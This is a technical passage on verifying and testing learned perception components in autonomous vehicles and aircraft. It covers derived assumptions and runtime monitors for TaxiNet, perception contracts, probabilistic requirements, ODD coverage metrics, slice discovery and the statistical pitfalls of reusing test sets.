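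1. *Add an error state.* The algorithm combines the model with the safety property, so that every violation ends in a special error state. Here, leaving the lane leads to it.
2. *Hide internal actions.* The commands "step left" and "step right" pass between the controller and the vehicle, and the network has no part in them. Only the positions and the estimates stay visible.
3. *Propagate errors backward.* If the vehicle is at the left edge and the estimate is "right", the departure from the lane follows automatically. The algorithm therefore marks the estimate itself as the error, since this is the last point at which the network could have prevented it.
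4. *Determinise.* After hiding, several different situations can look the same from outside. The algorithm merges them into one state, and treats the merged state as an error if any of the situations in it is one.
5. *Complete the model.* Some sequences never occur, such as a jump from the left edge to the right edge in one step. The algorithm sends these to a harmless extra state, so that the assumption doesn't restrict them.
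6. *Remove the error state*, along with every transition into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

The derived requirement is that the network must not report "right" when the vehicle is at the left edge, or "left" when it is at the right edge. The other four of the six possible errors all involve the centre and are tolerable. An ordinary accuracy requirement would count all six equally.

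The four errors are tolerable only if the sole requirement is that the vehicle stays in the lane. A useless network that always outputs "centre" would also satisfy the assumption, because a vehicle in this model never drifts. If wind could push a vehicle one position sideways while it held its course, the output "centre" at the right edge could send it out of the lane, and the network would have to meet a stricter requirement. A coarse model can therefore produce a requirement that is too weak, and the algorithm cannot detect this.

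### When only the estimates are visible

The rule against confusing the two sides refers to the vehicle's true position. A tester knows this position in a simulator, but a vehicle on the road has only the network's estimate of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also compute an assumption about the estimates alone, which a runtime monitor can check while the vehicle is moving. They show that leaving out the true positions can make the assumption stricter but never looser.

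Suppose the monitor has no information about where the three-position vehicle started. The estimate "left" makes the vehicle step right, which is safe from the left edge or the centre but not from the right edge. Under step 4, one unsafe possibility is enough to rule out an estimate, so the monitor has to forbid "left" and, for the same reason, "right", which leaves only "centre". It would therefore stop a vehicle at the left edge even if the network correctly reported "left".

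If the vehicle always starts in the centre, the monitor can count the reports of "left" and "right". Each "left" moves the vehicle one step to the right and each "right" moves it one step back, so the two totals may never differ by more than one. Two reports of "left" in a row at the start would break this rule. The monitor works out the vehicle's position from its starting point and its movements since, a method called dead reckoning. Within the model, the monitor forbids only unsafe sequences of reports, but on a real road a single skid would make the calculated position wrong.

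### Results for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, the network that guides a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Their coarsest model has three positions across the taxiway and three headings, and its controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction. The 8 m limit is much looser than the 1.5 m limit in the simulation study, which this model could not represent because its middle position is over 5 m wide.

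With perfect estimates, the model contained no errors. The team then let the estimates take any value, because unfamiliar scenes or deliberate attacks can make even an accurate network fail badly. For the coarsest model, which had 99 states, the assumption about the estimates had 7 states. The finest model had 92,709 states and 303 possible outputs, and the algorithm took 81.5 seconds to produce an assumption with 301 states. Finer models will eventually become too large to analyse, a familiar problem with this kind of exhaustive checking.

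The seven states correspond to the combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the coarsest model. The TaxiNet monitor is therefore also a form of dead reckoning, and it relies on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts.

The assumption that includes true positions gives rules for single images, which are easier to use in testing. For example, if the aircraft is right of the centre and pointing right, the network is allowed to report exactly that, or "right and straight", or "centre and pointing right". All three make the controller turn left. An industrial partner is using such rules to help work out its requirements for the network.

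The paper's appendix gives error probabilities measured on 11,108 images, which show how much the rules add to an accuracy score. If the errors in the two outputs are independent, as the paper's model assumes, both outputs are correct about 31 per cent of the time when the aircraft is right of the centre and points right, and equally often when it is left of the centre and points left. But the network gives an acceptable answer in 74 per cent of the cases on the right and 97 per cent on the left. Nearly all the dangerous errors are therefore on the right, but a team that looked only at accuracy would consider the two sides equally weak.

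Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that the probability of the monitor intervening approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though much more slowly for a more accurate network. With the probabilities in the appendix, the monitor would intervene in about 8 per cent of runs by the second decision, 27 per cent by the fifth and 49 per cent by the tenth. These figures rest on the assumption that errors at successive decisions are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for consecutive frames of a pedestrian.

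The model aborts a run when the monitor intervenes. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop safely, but one that stopped within ten decisions in half of all runs would be impractical to operate. For this network, the result is more useful during development, as evidence that the network needs to improve or that the controller should tolerate more errors.

### Why the network itself usually stays unproved

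The rule also requires the network to satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove. The network is too complex, and nobody can describe mathematically how light, weather and a camera produce an image.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), proposed proving it one region at a time. Nearby inputs with the same label are grouped, and a solver tries to prove that the network gives that label everywhere in the region around each group. The proven regions become the network's contract.

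One formal analysis examined ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks. Each network has 300 internal nodes and only five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Starting from about 2.7 million labelled inputs, the analysis proved 177 regions of the input space safe. In 125 of these, the network could not give any wrong advice. In the other 52, the proof excluded only particular wrong answers. A partial proof can be enough. For example, a car may safely mistake a green traffic light for a yellow one, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

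Cameras make the problem far harder. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256¹'⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different values, and verifying even simple networks is NP-complete, so the computing time of any known method can become impractically long as the network grows. A region around one photograph of a street also contains mostly slightly altered copies of it, and is unlikely to include the same street at dusk. Inputs outside the proven regions have no guarantee, so Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose a guard that recognises them and triggers a fail-safe action.

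### Perception contracts

Another approach replaces the proof about the network with measurements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, work in Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois. Their perception contract gives, for each true state of the vehicle, a set of estimates that the network might produce. For an aircraft 10 m left of its path, the set might contain every estimate from 8 to 13 m. The contract has to meet two conditions:

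- *Conformance:* the network's estimates always fall within the set.
- *Correctness:* the system stays safe whichever estimates in the set it receives.

These conditions conflict. A wider set is more likely to contain all of the network's estimates, but it makes safety harder to prove because the controller must tolerate larger errors.

The group's algorithm, DaRePC, adjusts the conditions under which the system must work to find a balance. It samples the network's estimates under many conditions, fits a contract to them and computes every state the vehicle could reach under that contract. If all of these states are safe, the proof is complete. If all the states reachable at some moment are unsafe, the algorithm returns a counterexample. If only some are unsafe, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes some environmental conditions, fits a new contract and repeats the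 analysis. These removals narrow the full range of conditions toward one set in which the system is known to work.

In a simulated landing, an aircraft estimated its position from a camera image of the runway. The team varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun, and wanted at least 90 per cent of the estimates to conform. To know this to within a margin ε, with a probability δ of being wrong, they calculated the number of samples as

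n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

which is about 34,500 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. They used 40,000. The formula strictly applies to a contract chosen before sampling, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so the real margin may be somewhat wider.

After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a range of conditions in which the contract was provably correct, with 92.4 per cent of the estimates conforming. The system generally worked badly in dim light, except when the sun's angle compensated for it. In nearly ideal ambient light, the same sun angle caused glare that hid the runway markings from the network. A domain assumption such as "ambient light above 0.6" would therefore have excluded some conditions in which the system worked and allowed some in which it didn't. An engineer could write the computed range into the ODD instead, but the aircraft would then need a way to measure ambient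 light and sun angle before landing.

The team checked the result with more simulations:

| System | Refinements | Estimates that conform | Safe inside the range | Unsafe outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 12 | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Racing drone | 23 | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

For landings from a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulations of it were unsafe.

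The proof's weak point is that it holds only if every estimate falls within the contract. At 92.4 per cent conformance, about one in 13 does not. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6 per cent of estimates conformed, but about 14 per landing still fell outside the contract, so the proof probably applied to few of these landings, if any. They were safe because the aircraft could tolerate occasional bad estimates, and the evidence for this is the simulations themselves. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

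Li and colleagues also point out that conformance measured in one set of conditions may not hold after deployment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by measuring how plausible the assumptions are in a new environment and weakening the safety guarantee when they look invalid. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates the bounds using conformal prediction, which uses errors on test cases to find a bound that new errors will exceed only with a chosen probability. The paper calculates separate bounds for different states of the vehicle, and the safety proof needs only these bounds, not a model of the network.

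Mitra's group has since used contracts to correct estimates while a car is driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the contract to find the true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these states.

The test used a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, or 73 per cent. Journeys in those 33 scenarios took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, so the car wasn't just driving very slowly.

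Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to estimates outside the contract, which held for 91.2 per cent of their test data. With the same networks and weather, the correction rescued 6 of the 15 bad-weather scenarios with the first controller, 12 with the second and all 15 with the third. How good a network has to be therefore depends partly on the controller, and changing the controller may be easier than improving the network.

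### Requirements stated as probabilities

Engineers cannot guarantee that a real network will never make a certain mistake, so a requirement that allows a small rate of errors is often more practical. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that derives such rates. In its example, a car approaches a crosswalk where there may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Engineers enter the safety contract for the whole car and the contract for its controller. The tool then computes the quotient of the two, which is the contract the network must meet. Here, it gives the lowest acceptable detection rates.

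A component can have a high probability of satisfying its contract just because the contract's assumption is rarely true. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a contract as a pair of formulas, an assumption and a guarantee, and counts a run as satisfying it if the guarantee holds or the assumption is false. A detector could satisfy the contract "if the pedestrian is visible, report them" in 99 per cent of runs because pedestrians were hardly ever visible. Engineers should also check how often the guarantee holds in runs where the assumption is true.

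*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely the whole system is to fail with a given network. The method starts from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true state. Combining this matrix with the controller and the vehicle's motion gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. Repeated multiplication then gives the probability of an error after many steps. The method treats the network as a table of frequencies, so it works for a network of any size.

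Earlier work had used a single table for all conditions. Watson and colleagues made one for bright images and one for dark images, because TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. When the aircraft in a dark image was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet more often estimated that it was turned to one side (621 images) than estimated its heading correctly (499).

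They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
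| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table gives a probability ten times too high for a bright day and just over half the correct value for a dark one. A team using it might try to improve the network in all conditions. With the separate figures, the team would have reason to collect dark images or exclude darkness from the ODD.

Nobody can predict the light for a whole journey, so the researchers also derived a bound that holds for any order of conditions. Suppose that each stretch fails with a probability of at most ε, and that the aircraft always ends it in a state from which this limit applies again. The probability of a failure in k stretches is then at most

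1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In constant bright light, ε can be 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 per cent for 10 stretches and 63 per cent for 100. For any mixture of bright and dark, the team used an ε of 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 per cent after only five stretches. Such a bound is correct but may be far above the true probability.

Watson and colleagues advise caution about their high probabilities because the models are so simplified. The models represent the aircraft's state with only five positions and three headings, and the network's errors depend only on these and the light. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also objects that the method gives no guarantee that accounts for the limited number of images used for each table. The comparison between bright and dark conditions is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

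### Interactions and end-to-end networks

In a second example from Watson and colleagues, a simulated race car had a worst-case error probability of 33.8 per cent on four left turns in a row, but 51.4 per cent on a right turn, two straights and only one left turn. The position in which the car leaves one segment affects how it handles the next, so a designer can't rank tracks by counting their difficult turns. The calculation captured this effect because it modelled the car's progress from segment to segment.

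Formal analysis cannot capture an interaction that its model of the system leaves out. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on past disasters to argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because safety depends on how components, people and organisations work together. In one of their examples, the Boeing 737 MAX-8, Boeing argued to regulators that one subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem differed in important ways in the MAX-8, nobody told the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed.

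This objection is strongest against a guarantee that engineers write for a component in isolation and then reuse elsewhere. Engineers derive a weakest assumption from the safety of the whole modelled system, so it covers the interaction between the network and its controller, but they have to compute it again whenever the controller or the vehicle changes. Traffic is harder to include because vehicles constantly come and go. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) notes that existing contract frameworks apply only to systems with a fixed structure, and proposes contracts for groups of moving vehicles.

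All these methods also need an estimate to constrain, such as a position or a distance. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, so it may provide no such estimate. Miao and colleagues object that such networks don't bound the errors in perception, which limits any guarantee of safety. Engineers can still derive a rule about the network's commands. For the three-position vehicle, the rule would be that the network must not step left at the left edge or right at the right edge. In a simulator, a tester knows the true position and can check this rule for any network. On the road, a separate sensor would have to supply the position, and if that sensor also relies on a learned component, its errors need their own requirement.

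## Finding gaps and failure patterns in test data

A team can run a trained network on labelled recordings and list its errors. A pedestrian detector tested on 20,000 images might miss somebody in 900 of them, which would give the team a list of 900 file names. To write a requirement, engineers need a more general description, such as "the detector misses children in dark clothing at dusk". Several tools help them derive such a description from the listed images. Unlike a search in simulation, these tools cannot create new situations, so the team should first check which situations its test data contain.

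### Coverage of the operational design domain

Engineers can describe the ODD with attributes such as weather, light and road type, each with a few possible values. Ten attributes with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations. Few teams could collect even one image of each, and each additional three-valued attribute triples the number.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose k-projection coverage, which considers only k attributes at a time. For k = 2, a team checks whether its data contain every pair of values, such as "rain" with "dusk". Ten attributes form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has nine pairs of values:

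45 × 9 = 405

An image has one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 of the 405 pairs. Nine images would be enough if no pair occurred twice. With ten attributes some repetition is unavoidable, but 15 well-chosen images can cover all the pairs.

The team can require more images of important combinations by giving each value a weight. In the paper's standard version the weights multiply, so a weight of 3 for "child" and 4 for "dusk" means the data set needs 12 images of children at dusk. Coverage is the number of images that count towards these targets, divided by the number required. Images beyond a target don't count, so extra images of adults at noon cannot make up for missing images of children at dusk. The calculation leaves out impossible combinations, such as driving in the second lane of a road that has only one.

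Cheng and colleagues started with five images in a small demonstration with six attributes, including the weather and the presence of an oncoming car. Their tool repeatedly calculated which new image would add the most missing pairs of attribute values, and a driving simulator generated that image. After six additions, the set covered all 69 possible pairs but at most 11 of the 72 possible combinations of all six attributes.

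### What pairwise coverage leaves untested

The dummy that the braking car hit in the earlier example was child-sized, wore a dark coat and stood in rain at dusk. A data set with full pairwise coverage must contain a child at dusk and a dark coat in rain, but no image needs to combine all four values. Ten attributes with three values each have 3,240 triples of values, and one image covers 120 of them. Fifteen images therefore leave at least 44 per cent of the triples and at least 81 per cent of the four-value combinations untested.

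Covering triples takes far more data than covering pairs. For 20 attributes with three values each, there are 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples, which is still far fewer than the 3.5 billion full combinations. (Cheng and colleagues give 10,260 triples, apparently because they multiplied by 9 instead of 27.)

A single image per pair also gives little evidence of how often the detector fails. A detector that misses half of all children at dusk has an even chance of passing if the test set contains only one image of a child at dusk.

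The coverage figure also depends on which attributes are listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured the coverage of images used to test a network that marks railway tracks. The images contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7 per cent. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's mean intersection over union, a measure of how well the marked areas overlap with the correct ones, fell from 57.7 to 43.9 per cent.

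### Slice discovery

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a describable attribute, such as "children in fog". Slice discovery is the search for slices in which the component does unusually badly. Engineers either label each image with attributes or use a network to turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then searches for groups of images with a high error rate. The engineers describe each group in words and check on new images whether the description predicts errors.

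If the images have attribute labels, the description comes with the group. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, get these labels from CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text. For each person in an image, CLIP chooses between descriptions such as "young" and "adult". A search algorithm called SliceLine then scores every combination of up to two attributes. With the settings used in the study, the score is

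score = 0.95 × (e_S − e) / e − 0.05 × (N − n) / n

where e_S is the error rate in the slice, e the error rate overall, n the size of the slice and N the size of the data set. The first term rewards a high error rate, and the second penalises a small slice.

Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of 10,000 pedestrians. A slice of 400 people with a miss rate of 20 per cent scores 2.85 − 1.2 = 1.65. A slice of 100 people with a miss rate of 30 per cent scores 4.75 − 4.95 = −0.2, so it ranks lower although the detector does worse on it. The score helps to separate patterns from noise, but it doesn't measure risk. If those 100 people use wheelchairs, the second slice may well be more urgent.

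Checking on new images is essential because the search tries so many slices. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 162 slices defined by one or two attributes. If each slice had a 5 per cent chance of looking weak by luck, about eight would look weak even if the detector had no particular weakness.

### How label errors distort the slices

CLIP can label a large data set far more cheaply than people can, but it makes mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 samples per attribute by hand in each of three data sets, two of street scenes and one of railway scenes. The precision of the labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 and their recall from 0.23 to 0.98. These are some of the results:

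| Label | Data set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Cityscapes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Bright clothing | Cityscapes | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Dark skin | Cityscapes | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Young | RailSem19 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Not blurry | BDD100k | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Wrong labels can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of young people and 5 per cent of adults, but only 42 per cent of the people labelled "young" are young. The miss rate in that group is then

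0.42 × 20 + 0.58 × 5 = 11.3 per cent

Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this by calculating backwards from the measured error rates and the precision of both labels. If the label "adult" has a precision of 0.97, as it does in RailSem19, the calculation involves dividing by

0.42 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.39

Dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors in the measurements, so the tool discards a slice if the divisor is close to zero. The correction also assumes that CLIP's mistakes are independent of the detector's. The researchers found that this assumption doesn't always hold, and it seems doubtful for images of a child half hidden behind a car, which both networks may get wrong.

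They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with attribute labels, to test how many true weaknesses the tool recovers. The network under test had to recognise that each picture showed a person. It failed in about 5.6 per cent of cases, often by classifying a person in a hat as an object. According to the collection's labels, the six worst slices all involved hats, and all six were among the tool's top seven. Over a longer list of 60, the tool recovered every weak slice but also reported some false ones.

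The corrected error rates were less accurate than the ranking. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69 per cent. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38 per cent, and the correction raised this to 61. For people with a hat and no beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69 per cent when the true rate was 51.

The pedestrian data sets have no such reference labels, and some of their results look suspicious. On BDD100k, which includes many night scenes, the five worst slices all contain the label "not blurry". It would be odd if a detector did worse on sharp images, and fewer than half of the people with this label were actually sharp. The correction here divides by only 0.19, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes almost four. The other attributes in these slices, such as partly hidden people and dark clothing, are more plausible leads. On RailSem19,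 the study reports that the network missed 100 per cent of young people with dark skin. The difference from the average in the same table implies 110 per cent, which is impossible, so the correction probably overshot here too. The slice contains only 173 people, so the team could label them by hand before spending money on new data.

### Clustering the failures

Other tools need no list of attributes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduced HUDD, which takes only the images that a network got wrong. For each image, it calculates how much every neuron contributed to the wrong output, then groups images with similar patterns of contribution. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. HUDD can also pick out similar new images for retraining.

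Several of the same researchers later compared 99 ways of forming the groups. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) tested them on six networks for cars, including one that follows the driver's gaze and one that detects children left alone on the back seat. The method they recommend uses a general-purpose image network, rather than the failing network's internals, to turn each failed image into an embedding. One algorithm then compresses the embeddings, and another looks for dense groups among them.

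Attaoui and colleagues took images that the networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed on them, so that the true cause of each failure was known. The alterations included darkening the images, adding noise and drawing a mask on the driver's face. With the recommended method, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images in a group shared the same cause of failure. For 96.7 per cent of the causes, at least one group had that cause in nine out of ten of its images.

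Rare causes were harder to find. Among causes that accounted for less than 18 per cent of the failed images, the share with such a group fell to 85 per cent, and no method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5 per cent. Many of the altered images also had something obvious in common, such as noise across the whole picture. A further test on three networks used failures on unaltered images. The method found a group for every presumed cause, but only 87 per cent of the images in a group now shared that cause.

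Engineers still have to inspect the groups. The method produced 174 groups for the 28 causes it found, or about six per cause. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that this takes 91 per cent less work than inspecting every failed image, but they assume that a group takes no longer to inspect than a single image. Their earlier user study found that people need to see about five images to identify a cause. At five images per group, the saving would be closer to 56 per cent, which is still considerable.

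The team also cannot tell from the failures alone whether a shared feature caused them. If 80 per cent of the missed pedestrians wear dark clothes, perhaps 80 per cent of all the pedestrians in the data do too. The team has to compare the miss rates for pedestrians in dark and bright clothes, so it needs data on the detected pedestrians as well as the missed ones.

### Tests meant to lower the score

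Sahu and Carlan combine such tools in a process they call defect-based testing, after a method in conventional software testing. A good software test is one that could reveal a defect, and they apply the same idea to test data. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as k-projection coverage, and identify the type of defect it can reveal.
2. Measure the data. If they miss the target, add new images.
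3. Run the component on the new images. If its performance falls, the images are useful tests.
4. If necessary, repeat the process with another measure.

They tried it on a network that recognises stop signs and on the one that marks railway tracks. Collecting new images would have taken too long, so they altered existing images or generated artificial ones.

| Component | New test images | Result before | Result after |
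|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Artificial snow | 3.3% missed | 32.6% missed |
| Stop signs | Generated to produce unseen patterns of neuron activity | 3.3% missed | 98.3% missed |
| Railway tracks | Artificial fog | 57.7% overlap | 43.9% overlap |
| Railway tracks | Random noise | 57.9% overlap | About 5% overlap |

They then added a runtime monitor that rejects images with unfamiliar patterns of neuron activity. It reduced the miss rate in snow to 7.9 per cent among the images it let through. The published results don't include the share of images it rejected, and a monitor can achieve a low miss rate by rejecting nearly all of them.

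In the third step, a new test set counts as good if it lowers the measured performance. This criterion suits a team looking for failures, because another thousand easy images would teach it very little, but unrealistic images can also lower performance. Completely black images would make the detector miss every stop sign, and a miss rate of 98.3 per cent on generated images may mean only that no camera would take such pictures. Sahu and Carlan recommend checking how likely a suggested combination is, and give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. For noise and fog, a team could also use thresholds from human vision, as Hu and colleagues did, to exclude images in which people can't recognise anything either.

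The premise is also a poor definition. If a detector can cope with snow, a thorough set of snow images won't lower its score. Under the third step, the team would judge those images to be poor tests and discard its best evidence that the detector is safe in snow.

Adding difficult images to a test set also distorts the failure rate, as cross-entropy sampling does in simulation. Suppose a detector misses 3 per cent of 10,000 ordinary images, and the team adds 1,000 difficult ones, of which it misses 30 per cent. The overall miss rate rises to 600 out of 11,000, or 5.5 per cent. With 5,000 difficult images, the same detector would have a miss rate of 12 per cent. A team therefore needs one set for finding failures and a separate, representative set for estimating how often they occur.

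### Turning a slice into a requirement

Suppose slice discovery suggests that the braking car's detector misses 22 per cent of children in dark clothing at dusk, compared with 4 per cent of all pedestrians. The team corrects the labels by hand and records 400 new images of such children in other places. The detector misses 84 of them, or 21 per cent, which confirms the weakness. It misses only 6 per cent of children in bright clothing at dusk and 5 per cent of those in dark clothing by day, so the combination of dark clothing and dusk matters. The training set contains 40 children in dark clothing at dusk among 30,000 pedestrians.

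The team could now write three kinds of requirement:

| Kind | Example | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirement | The training set contains at least 2,000 images of children in dark clothing at dusk, from at least 20 places and at distances of 15 to 50 m | The training set has few such images, and people can see the child in them |
| Test requirement | In 300 separate approaches at 50 km/h under these conditions, the detector always reports the child before the car is 21 m away | After any repair |
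| ODD limit | The system does not operate when the ambient light is below a stated level | Retraining fails, or the images contain too little information |

The number of images, 2,000, should come from a learning curve like the one the National Academies describe. Requiring images from many places makes it harder for the network to learn the background instead of the child. The number of approaches, 300, follows from the tolerable failure rate. If the detector failed in 1 per cent of approaches, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without a failure. These approaches should involve children and streets that do not appear in the training data. Ashmore and colleagues note that a verification set may include cases that would be unsuitable for training but that engineers chose for a particular check.

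A light sensor can detect dusk, but the car cannot reliably switch itself off for children in dark coats, because it would first have to detect them. The limit on the operational design domain (ODD) is therefore wider than the slice of children in dark coats at dusk, and also excludes adults at dusk, whom the detector may find easily.

The order in which a team tries these options depends on their cost and on the harm the failure could cause. Attaoui and colleagues describe failures in which a seat-monitoring network misjudges child seats that contain a bag. They suggest retraining on more child seats with objects in them and, if that doesn't work, adding a radar sensor. They point out that this error causes a false alarm but no hazard, whereas a misjudged gaze could keep the car from noticing that the driver isn't watching the road. A team with a limited budget should probably fix the gaze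 errors first, even if the child-seat errors are more common.

### Failures along attributes nobody recorded

One objection to these tools is that they only find failures along attributes that someone thought to record. This is true of k-projection coverage, as the missing fog in the railway data shows, and Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own method. If their list had not included hats, the tool could at best have found an attribute that often occurs with hats, such as an age group.

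Tools that work on embeddings partly avoid the objection. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of them on the celebrity photographs. SVM FD described its weak slice as "a photo of a person wearing a hat" without using a list of attributes. The other two were less helpful. DOMINO put 64 per cent of all failures into its first group, and its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's first group had an error rate of 92 per cent but no description, and the researchers couldn't tell from the pictures what set it apart.

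None of the three groups overlapped much with the five worst slices along the recorded attributes. The researchers take this as a sign that the tools may have found weaknesses that those attributes don't capture. The groups could also have no common cause, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right because it relies on the same attributes.

Embeddings can also miss problems. Attaoui and colleagues found that the groups got worse when they adapted the general-purpose network to ordinary images from the car before grouping the images, apparently because the network lost features it needed to recognise unfamiliar problems. And if the recordings contain no wheelchair users, no tool can measure how often the detector misses them.

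A sensible compromise is to search the recorded attributes first, then cluster the failures that no weak slice explains. If an engineer sees that one cluster consists of people carrying umbrellas, the team can add "umbrella" to its attributes, label the rest of the data and measure the miss rate for people with umbrellas. The team should also include the new attribute in the coverage calculation. This will probably lower the score, because the team has not yet collected examples of people with umbrellas in every kind of weather and light.

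## What repeated testing does to statistical evidence

Every repair creates a new version of the component, and the team has to decide how much the earlier test results still count, since they came from the old version. The engineers have also seen which test images the old version got wrong, so a good result on the same images is now weaker evidence.

### What a single test can show

If a component fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

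(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for n above 30. The same calculation gives the 300 clean approaches required of the braking car for a failure rate below 1 per cent. A claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean trials, and a component that only just satisfies the claim will probably fail at least once in that many. Even a component with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once.

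Small experiments leave a wide range of possible failure rates:

| Result | Failure rates compatible with it (95 per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 5 runs | Up to 45% |
| 2 failures in 25 runs | 1 to 26% |
| 0 failures in 30 runs | Up to 10% |
| 0 failures in 300 runs | Up to 1% |

For the results without failures, the whole 5 per cent risk of error is that the true rate lies above the bound. For the result of 2 in 25 for graded braking in the REAL study, the calculation splits that risk, with 2.5 per cent at each end of the interval. A small number of runs is much more useful for revealing a failure than for confirming a repair. If a car hits the dummy in five runs out of five, the true rate is probably at least 55 per cent, but after five clean runs following the repair, the rate could still be 45 per cent.

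### Twenty versions on the same images

Suppose a team retrains its pedestrian detector 20 times and tests every version on the same 200 images. None of the retraining helps, so each version has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and misses 10 images on average. The probability that a particular version misses five or fewer is 6.2 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.062)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

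On average, the best version misses 4.7 images, or 2.4 per cent. The team would believe it had halved the failure rate when the true rate had not changed.

A confidence bound doesn't help if the team calculates it as though the best version were the only one tested. In 42 per cent of such comparisons, the best version misses four images or fewer, which puts its 95 per cent upper bound below the true miss rate. For a single version tested once, this happens less than 3 per cent of the time.

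These figures treat the versions' misses as independent. In practice, some images are hard for every version, so their results are more alike and the best result is less extreme. If all 20 versions missed the same images, choosing the best would add no error.

A team that fixes its 20 versions in advance can correct for choosing among them by dividing the permitted 5 per cent error by 20. The upper bound for a version with five misses then rises from 5.2 to 7.4 per cent. But in the development loop, engineers look at what the fourth version got wrong before they choose the data for the fifth. The correction doesn't cover this practice, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

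An experiment with random data demonstrated the danger of reusing a test set. Each of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63 per cent on the test set. The analyst had never trained on the test set and had used it only to check individual attributes, roughly as engineers use test images to check whether a repair worked.

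### Fresh, sequestered and reusable test sets

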